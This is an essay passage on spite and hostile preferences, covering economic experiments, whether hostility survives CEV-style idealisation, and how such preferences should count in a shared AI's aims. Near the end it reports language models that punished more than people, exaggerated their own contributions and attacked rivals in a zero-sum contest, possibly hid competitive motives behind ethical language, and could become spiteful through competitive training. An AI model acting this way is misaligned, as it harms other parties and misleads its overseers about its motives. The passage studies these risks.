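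Sample size is another limit, since one sufficiently hostile delegate in a thousand can be enough to ruin a random-dictator fallback for everyone else. At that rate, the two Spanish samples, with 1,377 people in total, would include one or two such people, and the results would not distinguish them from anyone else who had turned down 8 euros.

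## Paying to punish or to destroy others' money

A responder in an ultimatum game can hurt only the person who made the offer, and only by turning the money down. In other experiments, people can pay to reduce someone else's earnings at a price the experimenter sets, which makes the formulas for spite and envy easier to test. If Ben's utility is $x - sy$, taking one unit from Ada is worth $s$ to him, so he pays whenever $s$ is greater than the price, whether or not he is ahead of her. If Ben is envious instead and has less than Ada, then at a price of a third of a unit he spends a third to narrow the gap by two thirds, which is worthwhile if his $\alpha$ is above 0.5. An envious Ben never pays if he is level with her or ahead, so spite is easiest to identify in experiments where the victim has no more than the person who hurts her.

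### Punishing free riders

Most experiments on punishment use a public-goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a project that benefits them all. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor a net 0.6. If all four contributed everything, they earned 32 each. A free rider who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything earned 44, and the others earned 24 each.

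Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw what the others had contributed and could buy up to ten punishment points against each. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points cost one token each, and the price then rose, so that ten points cost 30 tokens in total. Against a free rider with 44 tokens, the first point costs 1 token and removes 4.4, so a spite weight of 0.23 is enough to make it worth buying.

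Players mostly punished people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. In groups that stayed together, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round: all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round: last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
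| Same group throughout: all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout: last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the opening round, punishment left groups about 40% poorer than they were without it. By the last round, it left them 10% to 20% richer, because free riding had become rarer and there was less to punish. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* summarises a 2002 version with a simpler price, in which each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Cooperation again rose over time with punishment and fell without it.

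Punishment may raise cooperation less in other settings. *Punishment*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies which found that the threat of punishment raised cooperation more in the wealthy, high-trust ones. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In most of the studies, the people punished could not retaliate.

Someone might punish a free rider to get better treatment in later rounds. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter (1999), in a longer version of the same paper, added sessions in which no two players ever met twice. Players punished free riders about as heavily as before, and some did so even in the final round. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* adds that people often punish free riders even when others cannot immediately see the punishment. Much of this punishment therefore seems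 to be an end in itself.

Punishing free riders could still come from envy, because a free rider always earns more than the people who contribute. Fehr and Gächter also asked people how angry they would be at someone who contributed 2 francs. Average anger was 5.7 out of 7 when the others had contributed 14 to 18 francs, and 3.8 when they had contributed 3 to 7. But the free rider is also much further ahead of the others in the first case, so either envy or indignation could explain these answers.

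*Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports a game in which participants paid to reduce or raise other people's incomes, even though nobody had done anything to deserve punishment. Inequality strongly influenced how often and how much they did so. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* examines how people respond to wrongdoing at different levels of inequality. Some of its 309 American participants learned that another player had taken 20 of their 100 points, leaving them with 80 and the thief with 40, 80 or 120. Envy would give them a reason to punish only if the thief ended up with 120. The results suggest that inequality was not the main motive. The two experiments are compatible if many people are both somewhat envious and readily angered by theft.

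### Punishing the generous

Fehr and Gächter's players occasionally punished people who had contributed more than average. A questionnaire suggested that some did so by mistake, some wanted to finish ahead, and some very generous players thought even above-average contributions were too low. It also suggested that free riders punished contributors in revenge for earlier punishment or because they expected contributors to punish them.

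In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. They ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Players could pay one token to remove three from another player. Antisocial punishment was far more common in some cities than in others.

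Boston had the least antisocial punishment, followed by Melbourne and Nottingham. Muscat had the most, followed by Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, people punished those who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders. Punishment of free riders varied much less between cities.

Envy cannot easily explain antisocial punishment. Suppose Ben contributes 5 tokens, Ada contributes 15 and the other two contribute 10 each. The project pays everyone 16, so Ben has 31 tokens and Ada has 21. If Ben then pays 1 token to take 3 from Ada, he is hurting someone who already has 10 fewer than he does. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* points out that the punishers also profit from the generosity they punish. Ada's contribution alone earned Ben 6 tokens. Either a spite weight above one third or a grudge against Ada would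 explain his choice.

There is good evidence that at least some antisocial punishment is revenge by free riders who were punished earlier. Across the 16 cities combined, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities taken separately, and weaker or statistically insignificant in the others. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was probably someone who had contributed a lot.

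Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in the least cooperative city to 11.5 in the most. With punishment, they ranged from about 6 tokens (29% of the endowment) to 18 (90%). Where antisocial punishment was common, punishing a low contributor did little to raise that person's next contribution. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how many players cooperated and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. The low cooperation in places like Muscat is therefore more likely a result of antisocial punishment than its cause.

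Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* warns against explaining the pattern by democracy alone, since China scores poorly on political freedom but had relatively little antisocial punishment.

The same population can also look much more or less hostile depending on the rules of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the standard game, antisocial punishment undermined cooperation. In the other game, where the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, players punished one another significantly less, and punishment raised contributions substantially.

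### Burning the winnings of the lucky

Public-goods games give people something to be angry about. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, removed most of that provocation but kept the inequality. At Warwick University, 116 people, mostly students, played in groups of four and first bet money over ten rounds. Two players in each group had 130 units to bet per round instead of 100 and later received a gift of 500, because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end of this stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

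Everyone could then pay to "burn" the others' money, though the instructions said "eliminate". Depending on the session, burning a pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence. Participants could not gain money by burning, and they would not play again. Even so, 62.5% of them burned some of the others' money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings.

Zizzo and Oswald compared this result with three published estimates of how social preferences are distributed. One implied that at most 7% of people would burn money, and another implied at most 34.5%. Only Levine's estimate, which allowed for up to 86%, fit the result.

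The low prices make the result less alarming. Destroying a favoured player's £11 cost 22 pence at the lowest price and £2.75 at the highest. At 2 pence a pound, a spite weight of 0.03 is enough to make burning worthwhile, far below the 0.5 used for Ben in the earlier examples. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop most burning. It reduced the amount burned, but raising the price from 2 to 10 pence made almost no difference. If linear spite were the main motive, each increase should have deterred the people whose weights fell between the old and new prices. Either few people had weights between 0.02 and 0.1, or the burners were not weighing costs against harm in this way.

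Most participants burned at least as much from the richest of the other players as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second richest as from the third. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) found the same pattern in 80% of those who burned or redistributed money. That resembles envy more than general spite. But people who had received no gift were more inclined to burn others' gifts than their winnings from bets, which a pure dislike of being behind would not explain.

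The favoured players also burned money, and they burned proportionally more of what others had won by betting. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that they expected to lose their own money anyway and were retaliating in advance. Someone who is £5 ahead but expects to finish behind may burn money out of envy or revenge, motives that the starting balances do not show.

Some burners may have misunderstood the game, but too few to explain the result. After Zizzo and Oswald excluded everyone who seemed confused, 62.3% of the rest had burned money. Among these remaining participants, the rate was 58.3% for those who had also heard a spoken explanation and 67.4% for those who had not.

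### Destruction with nothing to avenge

In *The pleasure of being nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) removed the inequality. In their repeated "joy-of-destruction" game, two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying money brings no material gain and, according to Halliday (2010) in *The Joy of Nastiness*, costs nothing.

In one version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so a player who lost some could not be sure that the other player was responsible. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. In the other version, everyone could see who had done what, and destruction was rare and soon stopped. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) quotes the researchers' conclusion that fear of retaliation, not kindness, explained the lower rate.

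The figure of nearly 40% is weaker evidence of spite than it may seem, because it is a share of decisions, not people, and destroying money cost players nothing. Anyone even slightly spiteful should have destroyed as much as they could when nobody would know, yet players left the money alone more than 60% of the time. Those who destroyed some may have been curious or bored. Revenge is also possible even when the culprit is hidden, since a player who has lost money may suspect the other and retaliate without being sure.

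In *The moral costs of nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) dealt with these problems by letting people play only once and making them pay to reduce another player's money. Two players with equal amounts each decided whether to give up some of their own money to reduce the other's. In one version, the other player's money might disappear anyway. Significantly more people chose to destroy it in that version, even though there was no later round in which to retaliate.

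A purely spiteful person would do the opposite. If Ada may lose her money anyway, Ben gets less harm for his payment and should be less willing to make it. Some people probably want to do harm but hold back because they would feel responsible, and chance makes that feeling easier to ignore. Whether Ben's delegate would also hold back depends on whether Ben's reluctance is one of his values or only a worry about how he would look to himself. If it is one of his values, the lower rate of destruction is a better guide to what the delegate would ask for.

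*An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* repeated the one-shot game with 172 people, after putting some of them in a good or bad mood. Mood made no significant difference. Eighteen people (10.5%) paid to destroy a stranger's money, which is consistent with Abbink and Herrmann's earlier result. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 16%. On average, participants thought there was a 23% chance that their partner would destroy their money, more than twice the observed rate.

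Perhaps some of the 18 were only trying not to fall behind. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a paper on cultural evolution, gives 2 dollars to destroy 4 as a typical price in this game. If Ben is sure that Ada will destroy his money at this price, destroying hers too costs him 2 dollars and closes a gap of 2 dollars, so he needs an $\alpha$ above 1 to do it. If he thinks there is a 23% chance that she will, he needs an $\alpha$ above $1/0.23$, or about 4.3. Nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution is that envious. Fear of falling behind can therefore explain only people who were both envious and much more suspicious than average. If Ben is spiteful, he needs an $s$ above 0.5, whatever he expects Ada to do.

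| Game | Cost of destroying one unit | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald: unequal amounts | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of people |
| Abbink and Sadrieh: concealed, repeated | None | Almost 40% of decisions |
| Abbink and Sadrieh: open, repeated | None | Rarely |
| One-shot game with 172 players | Some | 10.5% of people |

Even in the one-shot game, hostility depends on circumstances. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that people destroy more in Namibia than in Ukraine, and more in the dry parts of Namibia than in the wetter ones. In one study it cites, researchers used differences in rainfall to argue that scarcity causes the destruction. If so, some people who destroy a stranger's money in a dry region would leave it alone if they lived in a richer one.

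### Sorting people into types

Each of these games measures one kind of choice. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) fitted a single model to choices that could reveal both how people feel about others' payoffs and how they respond to kind or unkind treatment. They grouped people with similar preferences and found three types, none of them purely selfish. One type is strongly altruistic and another is moderately altruistic. People of the third type dislike others' gains when they are behind and behave selfishly otherwise, which is almost exactly the definition of envy used here.

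People's types were stable over time. Estimating each person's preferences separately predicted later choices only slightly better than using the three types. That is encouraging for modeling social preferences from limited data, although people who don't fit the three types would be the main concern in a system that gave everyone a delegate.

Bruhin and colleagues found no spiteful type, whereas Levine put a fifth of people in a group with a strongly negative coefficient. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the models. Levine's coefficient is the same whether a player is ahead or behind, so a refusal of 2 out of 10 counts as general hostility in his model, even if it came from envy. Bruhin and colleagues allow the two situations to differ, and they find hostility only among people who are behind.

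A model with three types could still have missed a very small spiteful group. It describes most of a sample, and if 1% of participants were spiteful, it would assign them to the closest type, even if the fit was poor.

In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review the wider literature and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind, while a minority are purely self-interested. Social preferences include envy and the wish to punish as well as generosity, so a selfish Ben would be easier for Ada to bargain with than many people who have them.

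### How rare spite is

The one-shot game with equal amounts of money comes closest to testing for unconditional spite. The victim has done nothing, has no more money than the other player and will never meet them, yet about one person in ten still pays to hurt her. Some of the others might do the same if the harm could be blamed on chance, so the share of people with some wish to harm a stranger could be higher.

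Several things could also make the rate too high. When participants can only destroy money or do nothing, any careless click is counted as malice. Fehr and Gächter made the same point about punishment, since their players had no way to reward anyone. Participants who can do nothing except destroy may also assume that the experimenter wants them to do it. Zizzo and Oswald never told anyone to burn money, but they encouraged participants to practise for at least ten minutes before deciding.

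The sums are also often trivial. In the experiment with the stolen points, 100 points were worth 25 cents. Someone who spends a few cents to see what happens may not want to harm anybody, and we can't tell from these games whether that person would pay a month's wages to ruin a stranger. As in the ultimatum game, players can only harm others by making them lose money, so the results are almost no evidence of how many people would want an AI to make others suffer.

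Unconditional spite strong enough to matter in ordinary bargaining is therefore probably uncommon, and 10% is a generous guess. Macé and colleagues likewise think that spite strong enough to do great harm is rare, but that doesn't show whether such people are one in a hundred or one in a million. Ruling out even a rate of one in a thousand, which could be enough to matter under a random-dictator fallback, would take a perfect test and about 3,000 people, none of whom tested positive. If one person in ten tests positive for various reasons, no sample would be large enough.

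Conditional hostility is much easier to find. Students in all 16 cities paid to punish free riders, and more than half of the Warwick participants burned money when others had more through luck. In some cities, people who had been punished then punished others who had treated them well. The share of people who will pay to hurt someone can range from a tenth to well over half, depending on who the victim is and what the victim has done. Most of them are reacting to something, such as cheating, undeserved luck or an earlier injury.

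## Whether hostile preferences survive idealisation

The students who burned money or punished generous players acted on what they felt and believed at the time. A delegate in a CEV negotiation would instead represent a person's extrapolated wishes. If this idealisation removed most hostility, the delegates would be much kinder than the students were. How much it removes depends on whether the hostility comes from a false belief, a passing emotion or a value that the person would keep on reflection.

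### False beliefs and passing emotions

Arbital gives two examples of hostility that would not survive idealisation. In the first, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long conversation about how revenge affects civilisations could change your mind. In the second, you want to outlaw green shoes and think you have good reasons, until you see a printout of your emotions that shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

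Idealisation removes hostile preferences most easily when they rest on false beliefs. Suppose Ben wants Ada punished because he thinks she burned down his barn. If lightning started the fire, a better-informed Ben would have no grievance, and his delegate would not ask for her punishment. Some religious hostility might disappear in the same way. One reply to Cederborg is that the word "heretic" may mean nothing to people who know the true cosmology, whatever it is. Another is that moral differences come largely from different experiences and knowledge, so extrapolation would remove much of the moral variation among billions of people.

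But knowledge can also create grievances. Ben might learn that Ada cheated him in a land sale he had always thought fair. Many wrongs go undiscovered, and a delegate who knew everything would know about all of them. People readily pay to punish cheats, so a fully informed population could want more revenge than the present one does, even if all its grievances were accurate.

Passing emotions are hard to deal with. Arbital's extrapolation includes some added self-control as well as self-knowledge, and the article concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. If Ben is furious on Monday and forgiving on Friday, the designers need a reason to favour what he wants on Friday. People usually judge better when they are calm, but some are calm about an injustice only because they have stopped expecting anything better.

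Removing momentary anger may reduce hostility less than one would hope, since in the earlier experiments neither mood nor frowning predicted who would hurt the other player. The green-shoes example also assumes that the campaigner is ashamed of the bitterness, but someone else might read the same printout and decide that people in green shoes deserve it.

### Punishment as a moral conviction

Harsanyi wanted social decisions to rest on people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. He accepted that even true preferences could be antisocial, so he needed a separate argument for excluding the antisocial ones.

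Cederborg holds that the wish to see wrongdoers suffer is often a sincere moral view. Facts can show that Ada is not a thief, but it is hard to see what fact would show that thieves do not deserve to suffer. Retributivism is the view that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about what fanatics might do with advanced AI, cites research suggesting that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers and don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent, but fanatics may abandon both limits.

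Cederborg expects such convictions to be stable because they are simple, with no chain of reasoning in which extrapolation could reveal a mistake. For example, a man might think that an AI is unethical if it fails to punish heretics, whatever good it does, just as most people would still call someone a murderer whatever he did after the murder. One of Cederborg's critics, who thinks the problem has other solutions, puts the chance that such convictions would not survive extrapolation at only about 20%, and adds that this estimate is neither stable nor precise.

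Another critic suggests that people call for heretics to burn largely because they are competing for status, in which case extrapolation might find that few truly want it. Cederborg answers with private diaries, whose writers worried about whether they deserved hell but took it for granted that heretics did. The diaries are not conclusive, since a writer may expect somebody to read them or may be working up feelings to display in public. Still, it would be odd if none of these people were sincere, and under a random-dictator fallback the problem arises even if only a few are.

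Learning where vengefulness comes from might weaken it. Macé and colleagues think deterrence probably explains it in humans. But the review by Jackson and others found that people often take revenge with little regard to deterrence, which suggests that the impulse has spread beyond the situations in which it was useful, or that it had other causes as well. Macé and colleagues also mention possible origins for other kinds of spite. Harming rivals can secure scarce resources, and hostility to outsiders may have developed when groups competed for mates or when people gained by favouring their relatives over others.

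Ben might learn all this and decide that hurting Ada is pointless if it deters nobody. But he might also be unmoved, since learning where a value came from undermines it only for someone who thinks it should still serve its original purpose. Parents who learn that they love their children because this helped their ancestors' genes to spread don't usually love them any less.

### How many people would create a hell

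People can believe in hell without wanting to build one. Thomas Aquinas wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", but he expected God to do the punishing, and most theologians would probably think a man-made hell blasphemous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey about something closer to what a delegate might request. It covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the inclusion criteria.

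One statement was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. This is a crude test of extrapolation, because people who believe in hell have to say what they would want if one of their factual beliefs were false. Two other statements concerned a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The table includes only people who agreed with the statement and also answered elsewhere that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever" and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

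| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there were no hell, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics, so learning that there is no God would probably not remove all of this support. Careless answers don't seem to explain it either. Agreement meant choosing one of the top three points on a seven-point scale, and "forever" was one of eleven durations, so someone clicking at random would meet the standard for any one statement only about 4% of the time. But someone who always chose the last answer would meet it every time. The surveyors also warn that online samples are unrepresentative and that answers to abstract hypotheticals are unreliable.

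If the 11% figure is right and extrapolation changes the minds of nine in ten of these people, about 1% of the population would still want a hell. That is roughly the share at which a random-dictator fallback collapses if the worst future is 100 times as bad as the best is good. But these people gave up nothing by ticking a box, and the survey does not show how much of their own future they would give up to see others suffer. That largely determines whether a harmless share of the AI's effort would satisfy them.

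Support for creating a hell correlated with sadism at 0.25 and with several measures of fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37. The link with sadism is weak enough that many supporters probably take no special pleasure in cruelty. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, an essay on how a taste for suffering could become powerful, uses "sadism" to cover both people who enjoy others' suffering and people who only think it is deserved.

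Extrapolation could affect these people very differently. A man who enjoys cruelty may wish he didn't, and with more self-knowledge and self-control he might stop. Some sadists are content with a willing partner, so an AI could give them what they want without wronging anyone. Neither remedy works for a man who takes no pleasure in Ada's pain but thinks justice requires it.

### People who reject correction

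Idealisation assumes that people should change their minds when they learn more. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, about 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence, and 30% of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. A fanatic may regard any change in his beliefs as heresy.

Whether hostile preferences survive depends partly on how extrapolation is defined. Yudkowsky's 2004 version moves people closer to who they would like to be. This could make a fanatic worse, since he may want to be more devout and less troubled by pity. Arbital's later list, which looks safer, replaces that condition with better self-knowledge and more ability to control or modify oneself. A fanatic could still use that ability to get rid of his remaining doubts.

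The essay imagines a religious dictator who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. If the AI served his deepest wishes, it might spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs. This is a stronger objection to an AI that serves him alone than to CEV, which depends on what he would want if he knew the facts, even if he does not wish to know them.

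Suppose extrapolation gave the fanatic the facts anyway, and this removed his wish to punish heretics. Cederborg argues that it would then have rewritten his morality in ways he would find horrifying. He would have little reason to accept the procedure, and CEV's main attraction was that people who disagree could all accept it. An extrapolation that reformed every fanatic may also change them too much to count as representing them.

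Any fanatics who kept their aims after idealisation would be harder to satisfy than the resentful bargainers in Kirchsteiger's model, who mind others' gains less as they get richer. The essay points out that moral desires tend to need more resources than selfish ones. Most people would be happy with a galaxy or two, but someone who wants the whole universe to obey his creed would object to disobedience even in the most distant galaxy.

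### How an AI could acquire spite

So far we have assumed that the AI reads people's values correctly and adds none of its own. But training could make the AI itself spiteful. Macé and colleagues describe several ways this might happen, besides spite's usefulness as a commitment device.

Competitive training is the most direct way an AI could acquire hostile preferences. Suppose two AI agents have 10 points each, and one can give up a point to destroy three of the other's. If the developers select agents with high scores, doing so is a mistake, because the agent ends with 9 points instead of 10. But if they keep only the agent that finishes ahead, it wins by 9 to 7. Over many such contests, the training could favour agents that want their rivals to do badly, since that desire reliably leads to winning.

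An AI could also learn spite by imitating people. If the people it copies often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, an AI with a preference for retaliation will match their behaviour well. A system that infers values from behaviour might attribute Ben's refusal of a low offer to spite when he refused out of anger. It would then extrapolate a preference he never had.

Faulty generalisation is harder to spot. In a repeated game, agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as nobody betrays anyone, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents might then punish that harshly in a new situation where somebody lets them down. A plain desire to punish may also be easier to learn than a rule for when punishment is worthwhile.

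Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents for their own scores rather than for beating others, replacing some zero-sum games (in which one side's gain is always the other's loss), and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. They aren't confident that these measures would work, partly because researchers know little about how the motives an AI forms early in training affect its final goals. They also want AIs to remain capable of punishing others when useful.

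### Language models in bargaining experiments

Large language models learn from human writing, so they might imitate human spite. Researchers have had them play many of the games described earlier, with inconsistent results. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three of four models accepted lower ultimatum offers than people do, and that GPT accepted 1 dollar in all 100 trials. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models rejected low offers unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers.

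Ultimatum experiments are famous, so a model that refuses a low offer may only be reproducing results from its training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this by changing the payoffs. Twelve open-weight models played the responder and faced nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each. In the altered game, a responder who refused still received 40 points, so even a selfish responder should have refused any offer below 40.

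The only model to set its limit where the new payoffs required was also the only one in the group with special training in reasoning. Two others moved their limits part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear limit. If a model can't follow its own interests in so simple a game, its turning down money is weak evidence of spite or envy.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most models refuse more unfair offers, an effect psychologists have also found in people. Its explanation is again that the effect may be well represented in the training data.

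In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for envy in eight models. Each model chose among four ways of awarding points to itself and a rival. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the rival had supposedly chosen. The researchers ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs. In one set, the options were:

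| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | What would make a model prefer it to the option above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | |
| B | 4 | 1 | Envy above 0.5, or spite above 0.17 |
| C | 2 | −2 | Spite above 0.67 |
| D | −1 | −6 | Spite above 0.75 |

The last column applies the formulas for envy and spite from the two-party examples. Envy can explain a move from A to B but not a move beyond B, because a model that chooses B is already ahead. With these payoffs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that badly hurt its rival, even when they lowered its own payoff. This looks more like spite.

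But the instructions described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was winning. A model that thought the aim was to finish first would behave the same way without ill will. Some of the classifications also depend on what the models said about their choices. With another set of payoffs, a Mistral model and Claude both kept choosing B and defended it in ethical terms. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call the Mistral model cooperative, but suggest that Claude's ethical language may hide a competitive motive.

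There is better evidence that models imitate people's readiness to punish. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated observers, based on four language models, with 1,159 people in a game where one player divides 30 points with another. An observer who has 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them to eliminate the first player's earnings. The models punished more than the people did. The odds that an observer would punish were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

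The models' punishments rose sharply when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, but rose little more as the split became more unequal. A spiteful observer would want to wipe out 15 points almost as much as 16. An envious one would also mind the even split, which leaves both players with more than the observer's 10. The models seem to have been enforcing a fairness rule, and they gave less weight than people did to what they gave up by punishing. Asking them to report their emotions first made most of them punish more.

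Other experiments suggest that models can be easier to bargain with than people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review, describes a multiplayer bargaining study in which groups of models and groups of people gained about the same in total. The models made cautious proposals that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Models may also react less to disappointing behaviour from others. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a repeated public-goods game. People's contributions fell over time, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models did not revise their beliefs about the other players between rounds.

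Whether language models are hostile or cooperative depends a lot on how researchers describe the situation. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put models in a high-stakes contest that only one could win, and they exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their rivals. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models tended to cooperate and maximise the total payoff when they were told that there would be several rounds and that the game was not zero-sum. Bin Tareaf found that merely reversing the order of two options lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. If language models acted as delegates in a simulated negotiation, Ada's share could depend on how someone had worded the instructions to Ben's delegate.

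## Arguments for and against giving hostile preferences no weight

If some people would still want others hurt after idealisation, the designers of a shared AI have to decide whether those wishes should influence what it does. In 1979 the economist Amartya Sen published a comparison that makes the choice hard to avoid. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts it in an article on which preferences the law should serve. With Ben as the poorer of two people, Ada as the richer, and some invented utilities, it looks like this:

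| State | Ben | Ada | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Redistribution | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Torture | 8 | 6 | 14 |

In one state, an egalitarian government gives some of Ada's wealth to Ben. In another, it leaves her wealth alone but lets Ben torture her, and his sadistic pleasure is worth exactly as much to him as the money would have been. Someone who accepts welfarism, the view that only people's levels of well-being matter, has to rate the two states equally. The sum of utilities and Nash's product also rate them equally, because both formulas depend only on the utilities, which are the same in both states.

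Sen thinks this counts against welfarism, because pleasure in torturing someone should not automatically weigh as much as an equal pleasure in food or shelter. The designers could still give the torturer's pleasure a smaller weight or none, or they could count it in full and rely on something else to protect Ada.

### What goodwill can require

Harsanyi argued for excluding hostile preferences in an essay in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He was a utilitarian who held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. Yet he would leave "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the social total, even when they are a person's true preferences and not the result of error or passing anger.

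He starts from the premise that the reason to care about other people's preferences is general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards Ben gives others a reason to help him get what he wants, but it can't oblige them to help him hurt Ada out of malice, since that would be the opposite of goodwill towards her. Ben still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", and his hostile preferences have no claim to be counted.

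Giving hostile preferences no weight removes only Ben's claim to the AI's help in hurting Ada. His wishes for food, company and a long life still count exactly as much as hers, and so would his pain if somebody tortured him.

Still, it isn't obvious why goodwill towards Ada should cancel Ben's claim rather than outweigh it. If both need the last bed in a hospital, helping one means failing the other, but nobody concludes that the loser's need had no weight. Harsanyi has to say that Ada's loss is only a side effect when Ben wants to recover, but is what he wants when he wants her to suffer.

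Excluding hostile preferences is also in some tension with Harsanyi's best-known argument for utilitarianism, from 1953. Harsanyi considers what rule self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone with an equal chance of being Ben or Ada would want the rule to count any pleasure Ben got from hurting Ada, since that pleasure might turn out to be their own. Chang cites the philosopher Eric Rakowski's objection that utilitarians who leave such preferences out have abandoned the idea that motivated them. Chang responds by starting from a different idea, an ideal observer who has equal concern and respect for everyone. That works, but the case for exclusion then depends on which starting point one accepts.

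Harsanyi was also writing about what people owe one another. A delegate in a negotiation can get concessions even from people who owe it nothing and would like to refuse. His argument therefore applies mainly to the designers, who decide what the AI will offer to do for Ben in the first place.

### Counting some people more than once

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion in 1977 with a different argument. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might have a personal preference for segregation because it improves his own chances, or an external one because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only the personal preference, because counting the external one too is "a form of double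 counting".

Suppose Ada would gain 10 from a hospital bed and Ben would gain 8. If only need counts, Ada gets it. Now suppose Carol, who is healthy, dislikes Ada and would gain 3 in satisfaction if Ada went without. Counting Carol's preference raises the total for giving the bed to Ben to 11, so Ada loses it to someone who needs it less because a bystander dislikes her.

The legal theorist H. L. A. Hart replied that this is not double counting, because Carol has one set of feelings and the calculation includes them once. Ignoring them would be undercounting, which fails to treat Carol as an equal. Chang agrees that Dworkin's charge assumes what it should prove, since counting Carol's dislike looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that the phrase "double counting" summarised his argument and wasn't meant to make it.

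The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version is more exact. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, separates a person's welfare, meaning happiness, from that person's preferences, which may include concern for others. In his example, his own preferences are

$$u_k = w_k + aW_{-k}$$

where $w_k$ is his welfare, $W_{-k}$ is everyone else's combined welfare, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that he declines to disclose. If the social total already includes everyone's welfare in full, he sees no reason to add his partial concern for them on top.

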